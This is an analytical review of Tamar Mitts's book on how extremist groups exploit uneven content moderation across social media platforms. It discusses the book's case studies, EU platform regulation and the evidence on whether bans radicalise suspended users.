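# Tamar Mitts's "Safe Havens for Hate": how extremist groups adapt to uneven content moderation

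## Why does the book expect extremist groups to move between platforms?

*Safe Havens for Hate: The Challenge of Moderating Online Extremism*, by the Columbia University political scientist Tamar Mitts, was published by Princeton University Press in March 2025. The book is about content moderation, in which social media platforms set rules on what people may post and enforce them by removing posts or suspending accounts. Mitts argues that militant and hate organisations survive bans because platforms enforce different rules. She followed 114 of these organisations across 67 platforms, according to *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025). They range from the Islamic State and the Taliban to the Proud Boys, an American far-right organisation.

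The book tries to explain why extremist groups have stayed online even as moderation has increased. According to *Moderating Extremism*, a page about the project from Columbia's Saltzman Institute, technology companies wrote new guidelines and invested in tools for finding and deleting harmful material, yet many extremist actors kept spreading propaganda, recruiting and inspiring violence. Mitts writes in *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*, a March 2025 essay in TIME, that takedowns on the major sites have soared over several years, but extremists still find plenty of places to organise. She thinks the usual demand that platforms do more misplaces the problem, because deplatforming (banning a person or group from a platform) works on one site at a time and the groups use several. She calls a group's ability to stay active and effective online despite moderation its digital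 resilience.

The definition of extremism is disputed, and Mitts does not settle it. She offers three definitions that reflect how scholars have approached the word, one of which covers any ideas or preferences far from the majority's. In *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, Wang (2025) asked her whether this would brand minority opinion as extreme. Mitts replied that governments and companies often do reason this way, and that she wanted to study how they use the concept without endorsing it. She agreed that minority views can suffer as a result. When she looked at how governments handle the question, she most often found a narrower definition that ties extremism to calls for physical harm against people or property.

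### The theory

Mitts's explanation starts with governments. She told Wang that they and civil society groups press hardest on the largest platforms, especially those based in democracies. Those platforms tighten their rules in response. Smaller platforms attract less scrutiny, and Mitts adds in her TIME essay that they have fewer rules and smaller trust-and-safety teams, the staff who write and enforce the rules. Platforms therefore differ in strictness, which Mitts calls their moderation threshold and measures by counting the kinds of content their written rules prohibit. The most lenient are alternative platforms such as Gab, which are smaller, lightly moderated sites that attract people banned from the large ones.

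Extremist groups want both authenticity and impact from a platform, and the two tend to conflict. Authenticity is a group's ability to say what it wants without toning it down. Impact is the effect it gains from using the platform, which Mitts measures mainly by audience size. Facebook and YouTube offer a huge audience but remove violent and hateful material, while Gab and Parler leave more of it up but reach far fewer people. Featherman (2025), in *Why Propaganda, Hate and Political Extremism Thrive in the Attention Economy*, describes the resulting moves as careful calculations, however arbitrary they look from outside. Mitts therefore expects a group to choose a platform that is lenient enough to tolerate its content and large enough to be worth using, even if a more lenient one is available. She calls such a platform, where a banned group can organise and recruit, a safe haven.

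Mitts expects groups to respond to moderation in three ways, which Featherman lists as migrating, mobilising and messaging. A group that loses its accounts moves to a more lenient platform. There it mobilises supporters from a smaller but more receptive audience, since many users came with a grievance about how other platforms had treated them. A group that wants to stay on a strict platform changes its messages, as the Taliban did by writing less about violence and more about governance and civilian affairs.

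Extremist groups use large and small platforms at the same time, so "moving" is a slightly misleading word for what the theory describes. Mitts told Wang that groups use small platforms for internal communication, organisation and mobilisation while continuing to post more innocuous material on Facebook, X or YouTube. Featherman quotes a line from the book in which Mitts attributes their success to an "ability to operate across many platforms in parallel", which she thinks current legislation fails to capture. A ban on one site therefore changes what a group posts on each platform but leaves much of its operation running.

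A later report, *Digital Aftershocks* (2025) from the NYU Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the same division of labour. Violent Islamist groups have migrated to decentralised services such as Rocket.Chat while spreading symbolic propaganda elsewhere. The report also says that these groups are monitored more aggressively than domestic groups that espouse similar levels of violence. A platform's strictness therefore depends partly on who is posting, which a single threshold per platform cannot capture. Mitts argues that groups of very different ideologies adapt in much the same way because they share an online environment, not because of anything in the groups themselves. If platforms treat a jihadist organisation and a domestic militia differently, the two share less of an environment than Mitts supposes.

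### A worked illustration

A hypothetical example, with numbers that are not from the book, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a platform's value to a group equals its audience multiplied by the share of the group's content that survives moderation. Platform A is large and strict, with an audience of 100 and a surviving share of 0.2. Platform B is medium-sized and fairly lenient, with an audience of 30 and a surviving share of 0.7. Platform C is a fringe site with an audience of 2 and no effective rules, so its surviving share is 1.0.

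| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 21 | 2 | 43 |
| A loosens, share rises to 0.4 | 40 | 21 | 2 | 63 |
| B adopts A's rules, share falls to 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 28 |

Initially, B is slightly more valuable to the group than A, and C is far behind both, although it is the only site where the group can say everything it wants. If A bans the group, its value there drops to zero and the group's total falls from 43 to 23. If A loosens its rules instead, its value doubles and far exceeds B's.

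The last row represents convergence, Mitts's term for a shift by several platforms toward similar rules and similar strictness. B's value falls from 21 to 6, but a group that could use only one platform would go to A and get 20 instead of 21, losing little. The sum for all three platforms falls by about a third, but this matters only if the group uses all three at once and their audiences do not overlap much. So the case for common rules depends heavily on the claim that groups use several platforms at once.

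The arithmetic also gives fringe sites almost no value, which is in tension with the idea that groups mobilise supporters there. Both can be right only if each user on a fringe site is more valuable to the group. If each of C's users were ten times as likely to join as the average user of A, C would be worth 20, the same as A. Olaizola Rosenblat makes a similar objection, that the book tends to equate impact with audience size. Private messaging, anonymity, voice chat and recommendation algorithms can all make a platform useful to extremists. Mitts notes that encryption and privacy mattered when the Islamic State moved from Twitter to Telegram. In Olaizola Rosenblat's reading, however, Mitts's wider conclusions don't account for such features.

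### How regulation produces the unevenness

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the clearest example of a law that regulates large platforms more strictly. Article 33 defines a "very large online platform" as one with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and these platforms must follow the Act's strictest rules (Lacourt 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, stresses that the designation is based on size and is not a finding of wrongdoing. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their service, submit to independent audits, give users a choice of recommender system, keep a repository of advertisements and give researchers access to data.

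Telegram, which combines private messaging with public channels and groups, is Mitts's key example of a service just outside this tier. In February 2024 the company put its EU audience at 41 million a month and said the legally relevant figure was probably lower, since only some of its functions might count as an online platform, according to Euronews' *Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA* (2024). Commission officials doubted this and turned to outside traffic data, including an estimate of 50.7 million monthly Android users in just seven of the 27 member states, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU Builds Case to Place Telegram Under Stricter Content Scrutiny* (2024). Much of that use may not have counted, because the EU excludes messaging from the calculation. In its *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act*, Telegram claims "significantly fewer than 45 million"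 users for the relevant services as of August 2025, and it does not appear in the 6 November 2026 version of the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*.

Telegram could still be designated a Very Large Online Platform. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because one feature, Channels, which lets people broadcast to a wide audience, had reached the user threshold by itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). Telegram's public channels serve much the same purpose. Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox were designated in August 2026 and have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A safe haven that attracts enough users therefore loses the lighter regulation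 that helped make it safe.

Telegram still has legal obligations in the meantime. Virkkunen (2025), answering a question in the European Parliament for the Commission, confirmed that Telegram must obey the Act's general rules under Belgian supervision. A separate EU regulation requires hosting companies, including Telegram, to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority, and the Belgian regulator can fine an offender 4% of worldwide turnover. Kroet (2025), in *Belgian watchdog checking Telegram for EU anti-terror compliance*, reports that the regulator was notified of 454 cross-border injunctions in 2024, all about content on Telegram. The company told her that it handles these requests within the hour and removed 549 items that year.

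On paper, then, EU law does not leave the gap between platforms' moderation of terrorist propaganda that the theory depends on. The gap is wider for hateful material that falls short of terrorism. Telegram's list of prohibitions for EU users covers spam, calls for violence and terrorism, illegal sexual content, and activities that most countries treat as crimes. The list does not mention hate speech, though Telegram says its examples are not exhaustive.

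Olaizola Rosenblat, who advises on technology policy at New York University's Stern School of Business, thinks the book oversimplifies these laws. Mitts sorts them into those that apply equally to all platforms and those that target only the largest, and doesn't discuss layered laws at length. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers any site where users can share content or interact, including online games, dating apps and instant messaging. In Olaizola Rosenblat's account, the book treats it much like the Digital Services Act, which applies to a narrower type of service. This matters for the first step of the theory because, where a law also covers small services, any remaining unevenness has to come from how regulators and companies enforce it. Showing that requires different evidence from a comparison of statutes.

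Her second complaint is that Mitts looks almost entirely at rules about content. Regulators also try to change platform design, such as features that help extremists find each other. They demand transparency about moderation and algorithms, and require procedures such as appeals and risk assessments. This criticism seems right, and the EU law illustrates it. Hardly any of the extra duties Rijo lists require a platform to prohibit another category of speech. They may still lead a company to remove more, since it has to reduce the risks it identifies, including the spread of illegal content. But this effect is indirect, and a count of prohibited categories could miss it.

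### Are large platforms still strict?

The theory assumes that platforms with larger audiences moderate more strictly. In the TIME essay, published in the same week as the book, Mitts describes two companies that had already departed from this pattern. Under Elon Musk, X sharply cut its trust-and-safety teams, reinstated banned extremist accounts and relaxed its enforcement against hateful content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its third-party fact-checking programme and rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some rhetoric it had previously banned. The campaign group UltraViolet dates Meta's announcement to 7 January 2025 and says that the end of fact-checking applied to the United States, while the hate speech changes applied worldwide. Mitts argues that such changes let extremists regain mainstream audiences and restart a cycle of radicalisation and recruitment that is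 hard to sustain on small platforms.

It is harder to say how far enforcement has weakened. In January and February 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram through the ordinary reporting system. Instagram removed seven percent of them, according to Israel National News. ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* links weak enforcement to extremist recruitment and fundraising. The removal rate is very low, but a single two-month test cannot establish how much of that is due to the 2025 changes. The evidence on the trend conflicts. Ynet News' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a study that found a steep rise in hate speech, and includes Meta's reply that its own data showed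 the prevalence of hate speech stayed stable throughout 2025.

Olaizola Rosenblat concludes that the trade-off between reach and moderation does not always exist, since X now offers a good deal of both reach and leniency, and Telegram offers a similar combination. Kirkus Reviews' *Safe Havens for Hate* notes that the book itself allows that X has changed the landscape. Large platforms can no longer be assumed to be strict, but Mitts's account of how groups choose still predicts what happens when a giant platform loosens its rules: groups should put more of their effort and more of their undiluted content there (the second row of the table). Part of the explanation by regulation also fails, because X's leniency cannot be due to falling below the regulatory threshold. X has 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, which puts it well inside the top tier, and the European Commission fined it €120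 million in December 2025.

Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, objects to the book's picture of technology firms as driven mainly "to generate profit". When he wrote, in April 2025, Musk was both running X and advising the US president as a special government employee, and Stabile took this as evidence that owners also use platforms for political ends. The theory's first step relies on profit-driven firms tightening their rules once government pressure makes leniency less profitable than moderation. An owner with political aims may accept lower profits and keep the rules loose. If he also has influence in government, the pressure itself may weaken or change direction.

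Stabile's other counterexample is a small platform that moderated strictly. In late 2022, users of the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network, began moving from Telegram to TamTam, another messaging app, to avoid takedowns. TamTam did not belong to the industry's main counter-terrorism forum and looked like a natural refuge, yet it removed more than a dozen of the network's channels. Stabile thinks such cases deserve further study for what they might reveal about close monitoring and public pressure. If pressure explains the removals, a small platform can be strict for the same reason Mitts gives for large ones, and size is only a rough guide to how much pressure a platform faces.

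## Where do the groups go, and how do they change their messages?

Mitts tests her theory on data about the 114 organisations and 67 platforms. According to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, her sources include the groups' online networks, archives of banned terrorist propaganda and data on the platforms' enforcement actions. She adds case studies of the Islamic State, the Proud Boys, the Taliban and QAnon, an American conspiracy movement.

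Mitts measures each platform's moderation threshold by counting the categories of content its terms of service or community guidelines prohibit. For example, a site that bans terrorist propaganda, hate speech, graphic violence and harassment would score four. This method works even for small sites that publish nothing about their enforcement, and anyone with the documents can check the count.

Mitts's main finding on migration is that groups pass over the most lenient sites if those sites have few users, which matches the theory. The reviews of the book describe this pattern but don't report how much a group's choice depends on strictness and audience size.

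Mitts told Wang that the most interesting pattern was how similarly the groups responded to restrictions. Their shared online environment may explain this, but so could the way she selected the 114 groups. Groups that adapt badly tend to disappear from view, so a sample of groups that are still visible would look uniformly adaptable whether or not their environment made them alike.

### The Islamic State and the Proud Boys

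At the end of 2015 the Islamic State moved all its media distribution to Telegram, and thousands of supporters followed, according to *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Twitter and Facebook had by then become hostile to jihadists. As the theory would predict, the group moved to a platform that moderated little. But Telegram's other attractions included encryption, file sharing and ease of use, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), so we cannot tell from the move alone whether light moderation or one of these mattered most.

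Telegram changed its privacy policy so that it could give the authorities a terror suspect's phone number and IP address under a court order. In November 2019 it joined Europol, Google, Twitter and Instagram in an operation that removed 26,000 items of Islamic State propaganda, according to GNET. Supporters then scattered across niche services while still trying to keep a presence on Telegram. The platform still offered encryption and file sharing, which suggests that stricter enforcement drove people away. But the new privacy policy also made Telegram less safe for them, which makes the effect of enforcement harder to isolate.

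Audience size does not explain very well where the groups go next. GNET's *Migration Moments* (2020) examined six messaging services, all much smaller than Telegram, that jihadist and far-right groups used or might use alongside it. The researchers compared the services' technical features and the companies' attitudes to privacy, security and regulation, and recommended focusing on features when addressing online extremism. Mitts's two factors do not predict which of several small services a group will pick, even if, as she could reply, the groups had no large, lenient platform left to choose.

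The Proud Boys case is mainly about timing. Kirkus Reviews reports Mitts's calculation that the group had some 50,000 Facebook followers by 2018, when the platform began removing the group's pages. A ban at that stage deletes the pages, but the followers already know the group's name and can look for it elsewhere. Featherman counts the Proud Boys among the groups that kept attracting support despite moderation.

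The 50,000 figure does not show how many followers went with the group. If one in ten did, the Proud Boys would have lost 45,000 Facebook followers and kept 5,000, probably the most committed. Whether that is a success for Facebook depends on whether the group's reach or its core membership matters more. Movements of followers are also hard to measure, because neither talk of migration nor activity at the destination shows that particular people moved. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, a September 2026 study of Reddit and the similar site Voat, found that these two measures can also diverge after a platform intervenes.

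Many Americans who lost accounts on Facebook and Twitter turned to Telegram, according to *Telegram's Toxic Recommendations Perpetuate Extremism* (2024), from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation. Telegram was less common in the United States until 2019, more than three years after the Islamic State had moved to the platform. These two very different movements both went to Telegram after mainstream platforms had turned against them, which supports Mitts's claim that ideology matters less than the environment.

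Mitts calls these moves strategic, which implies that somebody weighs the options. The Base, a neo-Nazi group, provides direct evidence of this. In *Resistance is Far-Right from Futile*, Kountz, Yachin and colleagues analysed 69 conversations from the group's encrypted chatrooms between 2018 and 2020 in which members discussed bans. The bans disrupted the group, but in response members worked out new ways to stay online together. This is only one group, but the conversations were private, so members had less reason to act defiant for outsiders.

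A few well-connected accounts also seem to steer such moves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, reports in *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* that a group with more than 6,000 Telegram subscribers connected many of the users who had moved to a new platform. Channel administrators also appear to have started the attempted move from Telegram to TamTam, which VOX-Pol's *The ‘Great Migration’* traces using data on shared links. Where a movement goes may therefore depend on the preferences of a handful of administrators, and these can't be predicted from measures of the platforms themselves.

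### The Taliban and QAnon

The Taliban managed to stay on a large platform. Its leaders used Twitter openly for up to ten years while the group was at war with NATO, according to the national security magazine War on the Rocks. In the six months before it took over Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban drew four times as much engagement on Twitter as the country's 18 mainstream media outlets combined. Its posts portrayed towns under its control as peaceful and stable. Mitts treats the group's shift away from violent content as an adaptation to moderation.

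The Taliban's political aims could instead explain the change in its messages. It was about to govern Afghanistan and wanted Afghans to accept it, so it had reason to write about order whatever Twitter's rules were. War on the Rocks contrasts the Taliban with the Islamic State, which used graphic violence to shock a global audience. Twitter's tolerance of the Taliban may mean that there was little pressure to tone anything down, or that the leaders kept their accounts because they had already done so. Comparing what the Taliban posted on strict and lenient platforms in the same weeks would help. If moderation caused the change, the softer material should appear mostly on the strict platforms.

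In 2020, when QAnon faced bans and declining support, its followers began using #SaveTheChildren, a hashtag from a legitimate campaign against child trafficking. They attached it to the claim that liberal elites ran a global trafficking ring. Featherman says membership then rose sharply. A platform could not block the hashtag without also silencing the original campaign.

Featherman compares this with what the philosopher Jennifer Mather Saul calls a dogwhistle, a phrase with an ordinary meaning for most people and a coded one for insiders. Such phrases limit the trade-off between authenticity and impact. QAnon's believers still understood what the hashtag meant to them, so the movement gave up little authenticity, and the respectable wording attracted people whom QAnon's usual claims would have put off. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that adapted messages can evade enforcement and also appeal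 more to particular audiences. But QAnon was losing support, so it had reason to look for a more popular theme even without bans. This case therefore has the same weakness as the Taliban's.

Groups also change what they post in ways other than rewording it. The Islamic State, for example, has altered its propaganda to get it past automated detection.

### Written rules and actual enforcement

Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the measure of moderation thresholds may be the book's most significant limitation, because written rules and enforcement often diverge sharply, as Mitts concedes elsewhere in the book. Some companies quietly ignore their own elaborate policies. Extremists may also judge a platform by their own experience or by what others tell them, without reading its rules. The chatroom conversations in The Base are consistent with this, since bans prompted members to look for alternatives.

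A count of the categories of content a platform prohibits would miss weaker enforcement unless the company also rewrote its rules. Straight Arrow's *Which social media platforms act as ‘superspreaders’ of hate speech?* reports on research by a campaign group, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. The group found that the identitarian movement, a white nationalist current that opposes immigration, had increased its online following by 70% in three years, or more than 3 million followers, and it blames weaker moderation. Its co-founder Heidi Beirich recalls that Twitter removed every account of this kind that the group reported in 2020, and she says that mainstream platforms have since become lax about enforcement.

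Even the written rules are hard to count. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, describes several tiers of policy on a typical large platform. A core policy covers all content, and stricter ones govern what the platform recommends, what advertisers may show and which posts can earn money. Many companies don't publish all the details. A platform can also reduce a post's audience by never recommending it, without prohibiting it, and a count based on the core policy would miss this. Mitts also told Wang that platforms tailor some policies to particular countries, so the same company can be stricter in some places than in others.

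The effect of errors in the counts depends on whether they are random. Random errors would make the link Mitts finds between strictness and migration look weaker than it is. In a simple regression, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in the counts that reflects real strictness. If half of the variation is noise, the estimate is half the true size.

Systematic error is more worrying. Large companies employ lawyers and policy staff who write long rulebooks, so they may score high even if they enforce little. The counts would then exaggerate how much stricter large platforms are, and the theory starts from that difference. The problem hardly affects the finding that groups use many platforms at once, because that finding depends on where groups have accounts, not on the platforms' rules.

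### Missing features and missing platforms

Mitts's measure of impact has a similar problem, because a platform's audience is not the same as a group's audience. Unity of Fields, an activist network that the NYU Center for Business and Human Rights classes as far-left, had just over 11,000 followers on X and just over 10,000 subscribers on Telegram, according to the center. Views of single posts can differ far more. A Telegram post by Unity of Fields that linked to personal details of a company's employees had 7,347 views within hours, while a post on X by another group, exposing a police officer, had 1.5 million by the next day. The comparison is rough because the groups and targets differ, but it suggests that a large platform's main attraction may be the chance that a post spreads far beyond a group's followers.

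A group's chance of reaching new people depends heavily on recommendation systems, which audience figures leave out. SPLC argues that Telegram's recommendations help perpetuate extremism, which would mean the platform can bring a group new people as well as tolerate it. Encryption and anonymity also matter because they protect members from the police and infiltrators. A group that values secrecy might accept a tiny audience, which Mitts's framework would treat as a poor choice. These omissions weaken her claim that migration is predictable more than her claim that it is deliberate.

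Olaizola Rosenblat also points to whole types of service that are missing. Mitts does not list the 67 platforms, but WhatsApp and gaming platforms are absent, and she deliberately leaves out the dark web. Each gap affects a different conclusion:

- WhatsApp is enormous and mostly private. If groups can organise there, they have less need for small, lenient sites, so its absence weakens the claim that internal organisation happens mainly on those sites.
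- Gaming platforms combine large audiences with live voice chat between strangers. They could be good places to recruit without being small or having an extremist reputation, which weakens the link between recruitment and fringe platforms.
- Without the dark web, Mitts cannot be sure that a group has declined when it disappears from her data. It may only have moved out of sight, so any estimate of how much moderation reduces a group's total activity is likely to be too optimistic.

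Some of these gaps would be hard for anyone to fill. The NYU report's analysts began by monitoring WhatsApp, Signal, Viber and Telegram, expecting to find operational planning, but they got almost nothing from WhatsApp and Signal because they couldn't access encrypted conversations. Gaming services and the dark web are easier to study, at least in part.

Stabile adds that Mitts concentrates on text. Video can spread without the group or person who made it. Facebook took down the video of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, but by then people had copied it to many other sites. Data on where organisations hold accounts would miss most of that spread.

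### Moves to smaller and larger platforms since the book

The NYU report, which covers late March to early June 2025 and two weeks in September, found that different movements behaved differently. Far-right groups operated fairly openly on Telegram and X, where analysts saw several hundred posts with threats or calls for violence. Violent Islamist groups mostly posted general anti-American propaganda, even on decentralised services, where users run their own servers and no single company is in control. They used links to send people to more private spaces for explicit material.

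These differences do not necessarily contradict Mitts's finding that groups adapt in similar ways. Groups with the same strategy could end up on different platforms because jihadists are moderated more strictly, which the report attributes partly to US terrorist designations. To test this, Mitts would need a separate threshold for each kind of group on each platform.

The NYU report also concludes that terrorist designations, combined with enforcement, can push groups into smaller spaces and reduce their recruitment and propaganda. This is a more optimistic view of bans than the phrase "safe haven" suggests. However, the analysts did not infiltrate closed groups, so they could see the loss of public reach but not whether private organising had also declined.

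British far-right groups kept using large and small platforms together. ISD collected nearly 45,000 messages from 55 Telegram channels around the 2024 knife attack in Southport, England, and the riots that followed. The groups used mainstream and alternative sites to gain followers and spread hate, and organised protests on Telegram. This resembles the division of labour Mitts describes.

In a more recent case, a group moved from smaller platforms to a larger one. After Tumblr and other smaller platforms took action against the True Crime Community, an online fandom of mass killers, a large part of it moved to TikTok, according to ISD's *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community* (2026). The fandom had been fairly isolated on Tumblr, but it reached a larger audience on TikTok, where the algorithm showed its videos to people who had not been part of it.

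This fits the theory if TikTok is lenient in practice toward this material, since a group should want a large and tolerant platform. ISD calls for more consistent enforcement there, which suggests that TikTok is looser in practice than its rules are on paper. But Mitts's measure would probably misjudge this case because it would score TikTok by its written rules. The case also shows why recommendations matter, since they brought the community an audience that it did not have to attract by itself.

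ISD links the community to at least 15 successful or disrupted attacks in the United States from the start of 2024 to October 2025, and to at least 18 more in the following year or so. The rate rose from about 0.7 a month to about 1.4. ISD notes that the increase coincided with the move to TikTok, but that doesn't prove the move caused it. Police and researchers may also have become better at spotting the connection.

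The True Crime Community is also not an organisation like the 114 in Mitts's data. *Subdued but Unbroken*, a study of far-right followers after deplatforming, describes online extremism as thriving in loosely connected communities without the formal hierarchies of traditional groups. Nobody in such a community has to weigh authenticity against impact for the whole group. Members can move to a new platform one by one, and its algorithm can then bring them together.

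## Do people banned from one platform become more hateful on another?

Mitts thinks a ban can radicalise individual supporters who lose their accounts. She argues that they feel wronged and spend more time on an alternative platform, where extremist groups use the grievance to recruit. Kirkus Reviews quotes her view that moderation often "motivates individuals to further seek out the banned information", on the same platform or elsewhere. She also told Wang that errors by automated moderation can cause a backlash when users feel unfairly suspended.

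In *Banned*, a working paper that preceded the book, Mitts (2021) cites Margaret Roberts's finding that social media users in China who had experienced censorship were more likely to look for the censored information and to mobilise against the government. Mitts accepts that the contexts are very different. ADL's *When Twitter Bans Extremists, Gab Puts Out the Welcome Mat* is closer to her case, and reports that Gab often treated mass suspensions on Twitter as opportunities to recruit. But joining Gab is a much smaller step than joining an extremist group, and Mitts's mechanism requires some people to do both.

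The book's evidence comes from people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab. According to Stabile, Mitts finds that those who moved to Gab after Twitter suspended them became significantly more likely to post hateful content. They also engaged more with content from the Oath Keepers, an American anti-government militia. Twenty-one of its members allegedly played a critical role in a conspiracy to storm the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to *The Oath Keepers and Their Role in the January 6 Insurrection*. Stabile doesn't say how large either change was, but the working paper gives figures for hate speech.

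### The Twitter and Gab study

For *Banned*, Mitts searched Twitter for accounts with the same screen names as 93,004 Gab users and found 30,444. She tracked these accounts between September 2020 and February 2021, when Twitter suspended 2,200 of them. Her results are about the 745 suspended users who posted on Gab during the study.

To measure hate speech, research assistants labelled 124,000 posts, which Mitts used to train classifiers. These programs estimate the probability that a post belongs to categories such as hatred of Jews, misogyny and support for white supremacy. Adding up ten of these probabilities gives each post a score from 0 to 10. Among people with accounts on both Gab and Twitter, the average Gab post scored 3.1 and the average tweet scored 1.1, so this group already wrote more hatefully on Gab, which had looser rules.

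Before their suspension, the 745 users' Gab posts had an average score of 2.624. Over the next 90 days, the average was 0.452 higher, or about 17%. But hate speech was increasing across Gab in these months, which included a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, so some of this rise would have happened without the suspensions.

A difference-in-differences comparison tries to remove that part by subtracting the change among similar users who kept their accounts from the change among suspended users. Over the same 90-day window, the score of users who kept their Twitter accounts rose from 2.639 to 2.940, an increase of 0.301. Subtracting this from the suspended users' increase of 0.452 leaves an estimated suspension effect of 0.151, about a third of the original increase.

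In a second version, Mitts paired each suspended user with someone who had posted a similar amount of hate on Gab beforehand. The table shows the results of both versions.

| Comparison | Change over 30 days | Change over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended users, before and after | 0.543 | 0.452 |
| Relative to all users who kept their accounts | 0.255 | 0.151 (not significant) |
| Relative to matched users | 0.454 | 0.298 (weakly significant) |

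All the estimates are positive, but their size depends heavily on the comparison group. The 90-day effect is about 6% of the starting score with one group and 11% with the other. The 90-day estimates are smaller than the 30-day ones and include the first 30 days after the suspension, so the effect was weaker in the second and third months. Mitts attributes this partly to hate speech rising among everyone else.

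It is not obvious that matching made this comparison fairer, as it usually does. The matched users' posts started 0.193 points above the suspended users' posts, while the full group's started only 0.015 above. Neither gap is statistically significant. But if Mitts happened to pick some matched users at an unusually hateful moment, their scores would tend to fall afterward, which would exaggerate the effect of suspension.

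Mitts described a later version of the study in an article with Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia. This version covers 762 suspended users and identifies hate speech by keywords. After suspension, they published more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab as before, while the number published by similar users who kept their accounts did not change. The suspended users were also more than twice as likely to complain about moderation, and they mentioned the Gab accounts of hate groups more often.

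The tripling and the 17% in the working paper aren't directly comparable, because the first refers to the number of hateful posts and the second to how hateful the average post is. Suppose someone writes nine posts a day, three on Gab and six on Twitter, and a third of the posts on each site are hateful. If Twitter bans this person and all nine posts move to Gab, their hateful posts on Gab triple from one to three a day, although the person is no more hateful than before. The average score avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how many posts people write or how many others see them. Neither figure measures total exposure to hate across the internet.

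### Did the suspensions cause the increase?

Mitts can treat the increase as an effect of suspension only if the timing of suspensions was unrelated to how fast users were radicalising. If Twitter tended to ban people just as they were becoming more extreme, their Gab posts would have become more hateful even without the ban.

Mitts argues that the exact timing of suspensions was fairly arbitrary because Twitter's rules kept changing. For example, Twitter did not suspend accounts for promoting QAnon until July 2020, so a user could promote it for months before losing an account. She also finds no clear upward trend in users' hateful tweets in the two months before suspension. On Gab, the suspended and matched users followed parallel trends until the suspension and diverged afterward. This is good evidence against the idea that Twitter was simply suspending people who were already growing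 steadily more extreme.

A flat trend before suspension is weaker evidence against a sudden shock that affected both the suspensions and the posts. Suspensions peaked in late September 2020, when Twitter was purging QAnon accounts, and again in early January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. Someone who believed the election had been stolen had reasons to be angrier in January 2021 whether or not Twitter had banned them. That anger would not show up in the earlier trend, because it began at about the same time as the ban.

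The comparison group does not clearly solve this. Mitts assigned random "placebo" suspension dates to users who kept their accounts, so that she could compare their posts before and after. Unless those dates clustered around the same two peaks, her method partly compares suspended users in January 2021 with other users in quieter weeks. It would help to repeat the analysis using only suspensions outside the peaks, or to compare both groups on the same calendar dates.

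The hate speech measure may also pick up some ordinary political talk. The words that best predicted support for white supremacy included #maga and #trump2020 as well as QAnon hashtags, and Trump supporters had many other reasons to use them that winter. This can't fully explain the increase, because most of the other categories also rose by about 20%.

The results also may not apply to everyone who is banned. About two-thirds of the suspended users posted nothing on Gab during the study, and people without a matching Gab account never entered the sample. The remaining 745 users had already chosen a site known for tolerating hate speech, and they kept using it. A ban might make such people more hateful while causing others to lose interest in politics. The study therefore cannot measure the average effect of a ban, which could be much smaller than its estimates or even negative.

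Mitts says in *Banned* that she did not explore the mechanism behind the increase. She suggests that radicalisation takes time, because the effect relative to matched users is not significant in the first two days but is significant within a week. Relative to all users who kept their accounts, however, the one-day effect (0.354) is significant and larger than the effect over any longer window. The results fit a burst of anger at least as well as gradual radicalisation by new acquaintances. The later version supports the grievance part of the mechanism more directly, since suspended users complained more. Their mentions of hate groups show contact with those groups but don't show that they were recruited.

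### The bans after 6 January

The suspensions of January 2021 were part of a much larger wave in which Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts and Facebook removed over 20,000 groups and pages. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023), which Mitts co-wrote, examined several platforms before and after the suspensions.

Their Gab data cover 17.5 million public posts from September 2020 to April 2021. Posts rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to 74,000 by April. Hate speech on Gab increased and stayed high. On Twitter it spiked in the week after the attack, then settled at 10–15% above its December level for two months. On Reddit it spiked briefly and returned to normal.

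This matches what Mitts's theory predicts for Gab, but it doesn't show that anyone became more hateful. Buntain and colleagues point out that the average can rise because existing users change or because the newcomers are more hateful. They call their study descriptive and do not claim that the bans caused the trends. Parler also went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it on 10 January, so many of Gab's new users may have come from Parler rather than Twitter.

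*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* examined the closure of Parler. It measured passive use, such as reading, as well as posting, across several fringe platforms. Parler's users became more active on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly. This result supports Mitts, and covering several platforms makes the study a better test of displacement than a study of one destination. However, these users lost an entire fringe platform during a political crisis. They had already moved away from the mainstream, and no website had punished them individually.

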